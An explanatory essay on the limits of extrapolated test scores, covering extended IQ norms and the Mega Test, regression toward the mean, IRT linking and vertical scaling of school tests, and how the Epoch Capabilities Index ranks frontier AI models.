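An IQ score is a relabeled rank within the norm group, and there are no ranks above the group's top scorer. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) has a norm sample of 2,200. On a normal curve, 0.135% of people score more than three standard deviations above the mean (IQ 145), and 0.0032% score more than four above it (IQ 160). In a sample of 2,200, we would expect about 3 children above 145 and 0.07 above 160, which is about one child above 160 in every fourteen such samples.

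If the 2,200 children are spread evenly over the ages from 6 to 16, there are only 200 at each age, of whom 0.3 would be expected to score above 145 and 0.006 above 160. A score of 160 therefore depends on the assumed curve, because almost no children in the sample would score that high.

A slightly different curve can greatly change the implied rarity. Suppose 95% of children come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14.5 and the other 5% from one with a standard deviation of 22.5, both centered on 100. The standard deviation of the whole population is still 15.

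| IQ above | Normal curve | Mixed curve | Expected in 2,200 (normal) | Expected in 2,200 (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.4 | 349 | 342 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 | 50 | 50 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 490 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,800 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 46,000 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

The difference between the two curves at 130 is too small for a school to notice, but the rarities they imply differ by a factor of more than six at 160 and about 75 at 175. We can't tell from the norm sample which curve is right. The mixed curve implies 4.5 children above 145 on average, compared with 3 for the normal curve, but a sample from the normal curve would contain five or more about 18% of the time.

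Changing only the standard deviation has a similar effect. Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, begun in the 1920s, canvassed 168,000 Californian pupils and found 649 with IQs above 140. Keating (1975), in *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, calculated how many there should have been. A standard deviation of 16 gives 1,042, which would mean Terman missed more than a third of them. The test's own monograph suggests 13.5, which gives 267, less than half the number he found. Keating thought it more likely that Terman had missed some.

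### Is the real tail fatter?

Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, argued in 1963 that very high scores are more common than the normal curve predicts. According to *Destruction of the Normal Paradigm*, he found that a longer-tailed curve fitted schoolchildren's scores better, and this curve implied that 342.3 children per million would score above 160, instead of 31.7. But Burt had only about 4,500 children. Even his own curve implies between one and two of them above 160, so the tenfold difference is mostly an extrapolation. Critics have also accused Burt of inventing data in his research on twins, which is a reason to be careful with his other figures.

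Later evidence mostly favors the normal curve, at least for the range it covers. In *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013) searched for large representative datasets and found ten. Most contained about as many gifted people as the normal curve implies, or fewer. This is good support for the curve near the usual cut-offs for giftedness but much weaker support at 160, because on a normal curve only about one in 700 people above 130 is also above 160.

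### The extended Wechsler norms

The WISC-V's publisher extended the scale despite the lack of cases. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the maximum subtest score from 19 to 28 and the maximum composite score, which combines several subtests, to 210. The extension used the norm sample and a group of highly gifted children, and kept the scores "consistent with the normal curve".

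Subtest scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so a score of 28 is six standard deviations above the mean, nominally reached by one child in a billion. A composite score of 210 is nominally reached by one child in nine trillion, and nine trillion is about a thousand times the number of people now alive. In the norm sample, only 16 children reached 150 on any composite.

The conversion table for the youngest children, aged from six years to six years and three months, shows how few questions lie behind these scores. On Matrix Reasoning, a subtest in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern, it works like this:

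| Right answers (out of 32) | Extended score | Nominal rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19 | 1 in 740 |
| 22 | 20 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 23 | 22 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 24 | 24 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 25 | 26 | 1 in 21 million |
| 26 to 32 | 28 | 1 in a billion |

After 22 right answers, each additional one multiplies the child's estimated rarity by 14 to 49, even if it was a lucky guess. The scores then reach a ceiling again, so a child with 26 right answers gets the same score as one with 32.

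Raiford and colleagues tried the extended norms on 108 highly gifted children. About 43% got a higher Full Scale IQ, the test's overall score. The average rose from 134.9 to 136.3 and the highest from 156 to 162. On verbal comprehension, the highest score rose from 155 to 180. The researchers conclude that the norms distinguished better among these children. The scores did spread out, but any stretching of the scale would have done that, and no child came near 210. The researchers would have needed an outside measure, such as how fast the children learned afterwards, to show that the wider gaps between scores reflect real differences between the children.

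### The Mega Test

Some amateurs tried to measure the extremes with harder questions. Ronald Hoeflin designed the Mega Test to distinguish people up to the one-in-a-million level, and the science magazine *Omni* printed it in April 1985. It has 48 problems and no time limit, and test-takers may use reference books. Redvaldsen (2020), in *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*, counted 3,258 readers who sent in answers, with a median score of 15.

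The questions were hard enough, but the norm group was a poor sample. The readers chose to take part and worked unsupervised. To link their results to IQ, Hoeflin relied on the scores they reported from earlier tests. People may misremember such scores or mention only their best one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the IQs that readers of the online forum LessWrong reported in a 2014 survey were about 10 points above what SAT scores would predict.

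Mega Test scores also correlated at only 0.374 with reported Stanford-Binet scores and 0.137 with reported scores on the Wechsler test for adults. These figures understate the relationship, because correlations are always lower when everyone in the group is fairly able, but they are weak support for a scale meant to identify one person in a million.

The top of the Mega Test's scale depended on how its norms were extrapolated. Hoeflin (1998), in *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*, explains that he had calculated the norms up to 39 right answers (IQ 168) from 222 reported SAT scores. Above 39 he had to extrapolate, "and opinions vary on how that should be done". His existing norms put the one-in-a-million level at 43 right answers, while a straight line would put it at 46. Seven of the *Omni* readers had scored 43 or more and none had scored 46, so the number rated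 one in a million was either seven or zero, depending on the method.

Another test designer normed the Mega Test separately. In the Mega Society's *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, he reports that the IQs he assigned were one or two points below Hoeflin's over most of the range and differed markedly only at the extremes. He put the test's ceiling at 178 and says Hoeflin put it as much as ten points higher. With the test's standard deviation of 16, a score of 178 corresponds to about one person in 2 million, and a score of 188 to about one in 50 million.

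Fitting a curve makes it match the scores in the data, but doesn't test it beyond them. Two curves can both fit hundreds of middling scores closely and still diverge at the extremes, because they differ in a term that is tiny in the middle but grows quickly further out. Adding more middling scores reduces the error of each curve without making the two agree at the extremes. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either, since its calculation assumes that the chosen curve is correct.

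Redvaldsen's own norming illustrates this. He used reported scores on three other tests to set the average *Omni* score at IQ 137, then fitted the 1,566 people at or above that average to the upper part of a normal curve. By this method, Hoeflin's official norms were 11 IQ points too high at 40 right answers, and the implied rarity of that score drops from about 1 in 124,000 to 1 in 7,000. Redvaldsen still thinks the Mega Test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level, at 46 right answers or more. But his table implies only about 0.15 people at that level among the *Omni* readers, and assumes that able readers who mailed in their answers were distributed like able people in general.

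### Why the highest score is probably too high

Even with a correct curve, an extreme score can still be inaccurate because of regression toward the mean. High scorers tend to have had some luck, so they tend to score lower on a second test, and the most extreme scores fall furthest. If two testings correlate at 0.9 and the mean is 100, children who score 130 will average 127 the next time, and children who score 160 will average 154. The second drop is twice as large because 160 is twice as far from the mean as 130.

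Luck on the day is only one cause of regression toward the mean. In *A Big-Picture Thinker Illuminates Identification and Ability* (Henshon, 2014), David Lohman, who wrote recent editions of a widely used school ability test, says that anything that lowers the correlation between two testings increases regression. For example, a child may develop more slowly for a year, or the second test may cover slightly different skills. Practice can hide the regression by raising the second score.

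The drop is large enough to matter to schools. *Testing and Assessment*, on Hoagies' Gifted Education Page, summarizes research by Lohman and Katrina Korb, who found that about half of the students in the top 3% one year fall out of that group the next. If scores are normally distributed, this happens even when the two years' scores correlate at 0.8 to 0.85, which is fairly high for tests a year apart.

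The top score in a large group is especially suspect because luck helps determine who comes first. The highest of 2,200 normally distributed IQ scores averages about 152, but if the test's reliability is 0.9, the top scorer's true level averages about 147. A tester who uses that single score to extend the curve carries those five points of luck into everything above it. The top score on an AI leaderboard is suspect for the same reason.

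### When extending the scale is reasonable

Linda Silverman, a psychologist who specializes in gifted children and helped develop the extended norms, says in *Lost* that people want extended scores because ordinary tests have no norms beyond the third or fourth standard deviation. These tests also no longer provide mental ages, so psychologists can't extrapolate ratio IQs for children beyond that range.

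Extended norms do separate children who would otherwise share the maximum score. On a single subtest, a child with more right answers never gets a lower score than another of the same age, so the rank order is preserved even if the distances between scores are wrong. The order is less reliable when a tester adds subtests together. A child with extended scores of 24 and 15 has a total of 39 and ranks above a child with two 19s, whose total is 38. Under the ordinary norms the 24 becomes a 19, and the order reverses. Which child ranks higher therefore depends on how far the assumed curve extends the top scores on each subtest.

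A rough estimate of ability is usually enough for placing a child. A school deciding whether to move a girl up two grades in mathematics needs to know that her class is far too easy for her, and it makes no difference whether her IQ is 160 or 173. Lohman goes further, saying that a second grader already doing fifth-grade mathematics needs harder mathematics, and that an ability score adds at best some useful background.

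Extrapolation can also be very accurate when a known mechanism determines the shape of the curve. Physicists say that half of a sample of uranium-238 will decay in about 4.5 billion years, though nobody has observed a sample for more than a tiny fraction of that time. They can predict this because each atom has the same constant chance of decaying, which gives an exponential curve, and because the ages of rocks provide an independent check.

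The usual argument for a normal distribution of intelligence also relies on the fact that many small, independent influences add up to a roughly normal sum. But this approximation is good near the middle and poor at the extremes. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of 13 or more heads is 13.2%, both exactly and under the matching normal curve. The chance of 20 heads is about one in a million, but the normal curve gives eleven in a million, so the actual tail is thinner than the curve predicts. A few influences with large effects, such as the rare genes that Burt had in mind, could make it fatter.

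### Checking an out-of-range number

The first check on an extended score is the number of test-takers who actually scored in that range. No *Omni* reader who took the test got 46 answers right, and a typical norm sample will usually include no one with an IQ of 160. Too few cases are also a reason to distrust an estimate above 16 hours for an AI model's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time), or a forecast of behavior too rare to have shown up in testing.

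The tester can then check how much the answer changes under other reasonable curves that fit the middle of the score distribution equally well. If an IQ of 160 could mean one child in 4,800 or one in 31,600, the tester should report that range. A figure that stays about the same under several curves deserves more trust, though all the curves may share a mistake.

The final check is whether extended scores have predicted anything. A tester can hide the top scores, fit the curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Stronger evidence would be that children with extended scores of 175 later learn faster or achieve more than those with 160. If nobody has checked, the tester can still report the child's right answers and say that the child scored above 145.

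## How can scores from easy and hard tests be put on one scale?

A tester can avoid extrapolating by giving high scorers a harder test, but scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. A child who gets 60% on an eighth-grade test may be far ahead of one who gets 95% on a fourth-grade test, or somewhat behind. Linking puts the scores on one scale by using items or test-takers that the tests have in common.

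### Why a scale has no natural zero or unit

Item response theory can't compare the two children by itself, because in its formula only a(θ − b) affects the chance of a right answer. Suppose a tester multiplies every ability and difficulty by 10, adds 50 to each, and divides every discrimination by 10. Someone with θ = 1 had a 73% chance on an item with a = 1 and b = 0. Now θ is 60, b is 50 and a is 0.1, so the chance is still 73%, and no set of answers could show which set of numbers is right.

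Software therefore has to set a zero and a unit. It usually gives whichever group took the test an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so fourth graders and eighth graders each average 0 on their own tests. Another convention sets the average item difficulty to zero. *linking and equating* (2014) gives an example in which this convention assigns the same zero to a preschool test of reading readiness and a postgraduate test on Middle English literature.

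To find the distance between two such zeros, the tests must have something in common. If the same people take both tests, their ability is the same each time, so any consistent difference between the two estimates of it comes from the scales. With children, this works only if the first test neither tires them nor gives them useful practice. If different groups take the tests, the tester can include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both.

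AI models are convenient shared test-takers because they don't get tired. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses them to link subsets of large benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on models that have taken several benchmarks. But Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, point out that no model takes every benchmark, so most of the table of models and items is empty. Developers also update their models, and if a model changes between two tests, the tests no longer share a test-taker, even if the model's name stays the same.

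### Linking two tests through shared items

Suppose weaker students take an easy form of a test, stronger students take a hard form, and three anchor items appear on both. The tester fits each form separately and gets these difficulties:

| Anchor item | Difficulty on the easy form's scale | Difficulty on the hard form's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
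| Mean | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The same items have lower difficulties on the hard form's scale because zero there is the stronger students' average. Two scales for the same ability can differ only in unit and zero, so a straight line converts one into the other:

easy-scale value = A × hard-scale value + B

The mean-sigma method chooses the line that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. The slope A is the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. The intercept B is 1.1 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.5. A student with a θ of 2.0 on the hard form therefore has 0.8 × 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.1 on the easy form's scale. (Discriminations convert the other way, by dividing by A.)

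Real anchors don't line up this neatly. If the easy-form estimate for item 3 had been 2.2 instead of 1.9, A would be 0.95, B would be 1.68, and the student's 2.0 would become 3.6. An error of 0.3 in one anchor changes this student's converted score by about 0.5, but it changes the score of a student at −0.5, in the middle of the anchors, by only 0.1. The link is least reliable beyond the hardest anchor, where the strongest test-takers often are.

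Mean-sigma also ignores how well each difficulty was estimated. Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, proposed a method that uses more of the information about each item. In outline, the tester calculates the expected total score on the anchors at many ability levels, once with the easy form's parameters and once with the converted parameters from the hard form. This gives two curves of expected score against ability, and a computer searches for the A and B that bring them closest together.

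In *IRT Equating using mirt*, Briggs tried several methods on simulated data, for which the right answer is known. Two groups of 500 students each took a 20-item form, and the two forms shared ten anchor items. On the first group's scale, the second group's true average was 0.5 and its true standard deviation was 0.8. The last column, calculated from these results, is for a student two standard deviations above the second group's average.

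| Method | Second group's average | Second group's standard deviation | Student's converted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Mean-mean (uses average discriminations for the slope) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Anchored calibration | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 |

Mean-sigma did worst because a few easy anchors got extreme difficulty estimates on the second form. One came out at −3.3, compared with −0.9 on the first. Mean-mean came closest for this student only because its average was too high and its spread too low, and the two errors partly canceled. This is a single simulated dataset with few anchors, so it doesn't settle which method is best, but it shows how much their scores can differ for identical answers.

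Anchored calibration, the fourth method, takes the anchors' values from the first form and fits the second form with those values held constant. Concurrent calibration fits both forms in one model. It treats answers to questions a student never saw as missing data and requires each anchor to have the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups. The tester sets one group's average to 0 and the model estimates the other's, so no conversion is needed afterwards.

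All these methods assume that the anchors work the same way in both groups. If a tester linked seventh graders to high school students using only the nine SAT questions that the seventh graders found easier than the older students did, the tester would conclude that the seventh graders were better at mathematics. Testers therefore look for anchors that don't fit the pattern of the others and may drop them. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives the long-standing advice to use at least 20 anchors, or 20% of the test, and to make them representative of the whole test.

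### What different kinds of link let a user claim

A computer can produce a conversion table for any two sets of scores, even two columns of random numbers, though a table built from random numbers would predict nothing. To separate strong links from weak ones, Moses follows a framework by Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, in which linking is the general term and equating is the strictest kind.

Equating two test forms has six requirements. The forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Test-takers at every ability level should have no reason to prefer one form. The conversion must be the same for every subgroup, and converting a score to the other form's scale and back must return the original score. Real tests never meet these requirements perfectly, but two forms built to the same specification can come close.

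| Kind of link | Example | What a user may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of the SAT | Either score can replace the other for any purpose |
| Concordance | The SAT and the ACT, a rival college entrance exam | The two scores hold the same rank in a group like the one studied |
| Vertical scaling | Tests for third and fourth grade | The scores lie on one growth scale, given the choices made in building it |
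| Prediction | The PSAT, a preliminary test, and the SAT | People with this score on one test average that score on the other, with a stated error |

A concordance can be accurate for a whole group and wrong for part of it. Mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total in one published concordance, so the right conversion differed between men and women and between ethnic groups. Dorans advises against a concordance unless the scores correlate at 0.866 or more, where knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. At a correlation of 0.5, reading a person's score off a concordance table is no better than guessing the group average, according to Moses's error formula.

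Because of regression toward the mean, a formula that predicts scores on one test from scores on another cannot be reversed. If two tests correlate at 0.8, a score two standard deviations above average on the first predicts a score 1.6 above on the second, but a score 1.6 above on the second predicts only about 1.3 above on the first.

An easy test and a hard test can't be equated even if they cover the same subject, because a strong test-taker has reason to prefer the one that measures strong test-takers precisely. The National Academies used "calibration" for links between tests that share a framework but differ in specifications, including tests for different grades. Moses avoids the word because it also refers to fitting an IRT model.

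AI benchmarks built by different teams rarely measure the same thing under the same conditions. A table that converts scores from one benchmark to another is therefore at best a concordance, which matches scores without making them interchangeable, and it applies only to models like those used to build it.

### Putting school grades on one scale

The closest precedent in human testing for tracking ever-stronger models is vertical scaling, which links tests for successive school grades into one growth scale. One test wouldn't suit both third and eighth graders, so each grade's test shares some items with the tests for adjacent grades. Testers use these shared items to link third grade to fourth, fourth to fifth, and so on.

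School systems have put scores from easier and harder tests on one scale for decades, and they have found that measured growth depends heavily on how the scale is made. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) built eight scales from the same Colorado reading results by varying the IRT model, the linking approach and the ability estimation method. Growth slowed with age on all eight, but its apparent pattern depended on how much each combination of choices stretched or compressed the scale. In *Practical Issues in Vertical Scaling*, Harris (2007) cites earlier studies in which the results also depended on the design and the group tested.

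The choice of anchors also affects how much growth a scale shows. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 in several ways. Growth looked much larger when the anchors came from the upper grade's material than when they came from the lower grade's. Much of the difference is probably because older students had been taught the upper-grade material and younger ones mostly hadn't. The upper-grade items also seemed less comparable across grades, so the largest growth figures came from the less trustworthy anchors. A scale for AI models could have the same problem if most of its anchors were tasks that developers had recently started training for.

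Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared the scales of 16 American states. They measured each year's growth in within-grade standard deviations. Average growth in reading fell from 0.55 between third and fourth grade to 0.29 between seventh and eighth, and in mathematics from 0.53 to 0.33. The states varied widely around these averages. In Wyoming, reading scores rose by 1.29 in one year and fell by 0.20 the next. The features that Dadey and Briggs could record, including the type of IRT model and the season of testing, explained little of the variation in reading, though the season mattered in mathematics.

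In two states, the first attempt at linking produced a lower average score for one grade than for the grade below it. The states and their contractors replaced that average with the value that a smooth curve through the grades would give. Dadey and Briggs object that allowing such adjustments would let a state produce any growth pattern it liked.

Even without adjustments, the data can't settle whether growth slows down. In the simplest IRT model, where every item has a = 1, the chance of a right answer can also be written as e^θ / (e^θ + e^b). A tester could therefore report e^θ as the ability score without changing the fit. Here is one student on both scales:

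| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Gain in θ | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| e^θ | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Gain in e^θ | | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The student's growth slows on the first scale and speeds up on the second. Both scales put students in the same order, so a tester needs an outside reason to prefer one set of units, such as the value of what students can do at each level.

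### Shrinking spread and changing content

On many vertical scales from the 1980s, the standard deviation of scores also shrank in the higher grades. Taken at face value, this meant that weak students were catching up with strong ones. According to Moses, nobody established the cause. Possible causes include early estimation methods, tests that measured several abilities at once, and scales without equal units. On later scales, the spread has mostly not shrunk. Dadey and Briggs found a downward trend in 9 of 16 states in reading and 5 of 16 in mathematics, but most of the changes were small. Florida was an exception, with an eighth-grade spread only about 60% of its third-grade spread in both subjects.

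The estimation method alone can cause some shrinkage. A common method combines a student's answers with the distribution of ability in the group, which pulls every estimate toward the group's average. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated four grades, each with a true standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviations of these estimates were 0.83 to 0.92. Concurrent calibration, which estimates the spread directly, gave 0.94 to 1.02. The pull is stronger when a test is less reliable. A test that is too easy for the top grade measures those students less reliably, so it will make them look more alike than they are.

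The subject also changes from grade to grade. Third-grade mathematics is mostly arithmetic and eighth-grade mathematics includes a good deal of algebra, but a vertical scale usually treats both as one ability. If schools teach division in third and fourth grade, a test with many division questions will show fast growth in those years and slow growth later. To define growth over the whole subject, some programs give every grade an additional test that covers all the material. That makes the definition clearer, but young children will get many of the questions wrong.

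A similar change happens when an easy AI benchmark tests textbook knowledge and a hard one uses long research tasks. Putting both on one scale assumes that the same ability produces success on each. If some models are much better at recall than at long tasks, the distance between the benchmarks will depend on which models the tester uses to link them.

### How errors build up along a chain

In the simplest IRT model, the slope is always 1 and the link is the average difference between the anchors' difficulties on the two scales. Suppose the differences for individual anchors scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.32, partly because of sampling error and partly because some items are relatively harder for one group. With ten anchors, the link has a standard error of 0.32/√10, or about 0.1. Testing more students reduces only the sampling error, so a link with few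 anchors remains imprecise even with a large sample.

If the errors in successive links are independent, their variances add. With a standard error of 0.1 per link, the standard error after k links is 0.1 × √k, which is 0.17 after three links and 0.3 after nine. Errors that all go in one direction add up faster, so if every link overstates growth by 0.05, nine links overstate it by 0.45. When the tester also has to estimate slopes, the slope errors multiply. Four slopes that are each 5% too low reduce the spread on the last test by about 19%, which would look like the shrinkage in the old school scales.

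In Briggs's simulation, three links placed sixth graders 1.785 above third graders, very close to the true 1.8. The first link was 0.016 too high and the second was 0.033 too low, so their errors partly canceled. The simulated items also behaved identically in every grade, which real items don't.

Briggs writes that concurrent calibration avoids this accumulation. It removes the separate conversion steps, but third and sixth graders still have no items in common, so comparing them still depends on the items shared by the grades in between. In the simulation, concurrent calibration put sixth graders at 1.781, with nearly the same error at each step.

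Additional links between tests help more. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones, so one bad link had less influence and was easier to notice. Even so, researchers have found drift in the SAT's scales. The equivalent for AI would be to run some of the same models on the first, middle and last benchmarks in a chain, as long as they don't score near 0% or 100% on any of them.

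### Where a link stops

That condition limits every method of linking. For example, if two tests each have 100 items with a = 1, and every item has difficulty 0 on the first test and 6 on the second, a test-taker at θ = 3 will get about 95 right on the first and 5 on the second. Each score estimates θ with a standard error of about 0.47, so the two scores together estimate the distance between the tests with a standard error of about 0.67. Averaging the estimates from 20 such test-takers reduces it to about 0.15.

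If the harder test is at 12 instead, even a test-taker exactly halfway between the tests has a 61% chance of getting everything right on the easier test and everything wrong on the harder one. Those scores show which test is harder but not by how much. Shared items have the same limit, because an item that one group always passes or always fails can't be placed on that group's scale.

The tester then needs a test of intermediate difficulty and test-takers who get some of its questions right and some wrong. For AI benchmarks, those test-takers are often older or smaller models, so an evaluator who keeps only the newest models may no longer be able to connect this year's tests with earlier ones.

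The approach can work very well within the range that the linked tests cover. Truong and colleagues report that an adaptive method, which picks questions to suit each model, estimated the accuracy of 172 language models on 22 benchmarks to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the questions. But linking tests doesn't create harder questions, so a model that answers everything correctly on the hardest linked test gets only a lower bound on the common scale. To place the model more precisely, someone has to write questions that it sometimes fails and find test-takers who score between the floor and the ceiling on both the old test and the new one.

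## Does an index built from many benchmarks still measure the strongest models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through the AI models tested on more than one of them, much as school systems link tests through shared students. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, updates the index as new results come in. Its *Overview* describes a single scale of "general capability" built from 41 benchmarks. No model needs to be tested on all of them, so the index can compare this year's models with older ones that were tested on mostly different benchmarks. But it can separate the strongest models only if some of the 41 are still hard for them.

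### How Epoch calculates the index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks, as if each one were a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which plays the part of discrimination.

Epoch estimates all these values together with a Bayesian fit, drawing thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty and leaves out release dates, companies and computing power, so the index's rise over time is a result of the fit, not an assumption.

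Epoch sets the scale's zero and unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because these two models' scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

A model needs at least four normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to get an ECI. If it qualifies, its other scores stay in the data, including those near 0 or 1.

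The formula comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind wrote with funding from Google DeepMind. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used least squares, which finds one best value for each quantity, and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. A model needed four scores to be included, but these could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

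Epoch moved the index to the Bayesian method in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The benefit is in estimating uncertainty, since Epoch can now put a 72% probability on GPT-6 Astra being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% on its being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures depend on the formula being right and on "more capable" meaning higher on this one scale.

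### Can it forecast progress or detect a speedup?

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To test the trend as a forecast, they fitted a straight line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a hard cut-off, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

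The paper's forecast of 0.55 units a year seems to have been too low again. The two anchor models are 0.68 to 0.84 units apart in the paper, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses, so the forecast converts to roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5 at 150 in late 2025, that trend would have put the best model at about 163 to 166 a year later, but the actual figure was 174. The conversion is crude because Epoch has changed both the data and the method.

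Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose rate of progress doubled, generated benchmark scores for them, and looked for a break in the fitted trend. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the break within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

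The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If there were a one-in-five chance that progress had really doubled in speed, and the method never missed a real case, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

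On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just under the preset detection threshold of 2. A later, broader analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), makes the speedup more credible. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast.

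These three measures are not independent, because they all rely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models intensively. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Acceleration may be absent because companies have not trained for such conditions, or because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

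### The scores in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 at its release on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. About a week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In a September data insight, Epoch estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but that it is a single data point.

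A model's index score can change over time. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data jointly, so new models and results can shift older scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 when it first topped the index, three points below its November score. A more recent listing, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives 173 as the highest score of any model, one point below Fable 5.2's original score. A gap of one or two points between two models therefore means little, particularly if the scores date from different months.

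Some of the data come from developers, who may publish only their flattering results. To counter this, Epoch runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It has no similar remedy for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch accepts that such training can inflate a model's ECI, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do it more. If they do, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

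### How little the older benchmarks add at the top

Epoch illustrates slopes with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI separates models near that difficulty much better, because a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Above that difficulty, WeirdML separates models better.

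The table applies the formula to the step from 169 to 174. The last two rows show hypothetical benchmarks with the same slopes and a difficulty midway between the two models. The noise column shows the standard deviation of the gap between two models' scores, assuming that a benchmark's scores vary by 10 points around the middle of its range. That figure is Epoch's starting guess for a typical benchmark.

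| Benchmark | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 | Gain in points | Noise in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.08) | 86.9% | 90.8% | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| ARC-AGI (145.4, slope 0.21) | 99.30% | 99.75% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Imaginary (171.5, slope 0.08) | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Imaginary (171.5, slope 0.21) | 37.2% | 62.8% | 25.7 | 13.7 |

On WeirdML the expected gain is less than half the noise. Averaging about twenty independent benchmarks like it would make the expected gain twice as large as the noise, while about one benchmark like the last in the table would be enough. The two models' relative position therefore depends heavily on whichever benchmarks still have a difficulty near 170.

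There may be few benchmarks left at that level. Epoch lists a best score of 100% on the second version of FrontierMath's top tier, which was among the hardest tests available a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% on it in November 2025. The best score is 90% on Mystery Game Puzzles and 79% on Chess Puzzles. If the slopes are equal, the formula for item information implies that Chess Puzzles gives nearly twice as much information about a model at that level as Mystery Game Puzzles does, and that the FrontierMath tier gives almost none. A general index that relies on chess to rank its top models measures a narrower range of skills at the top than in the middle.

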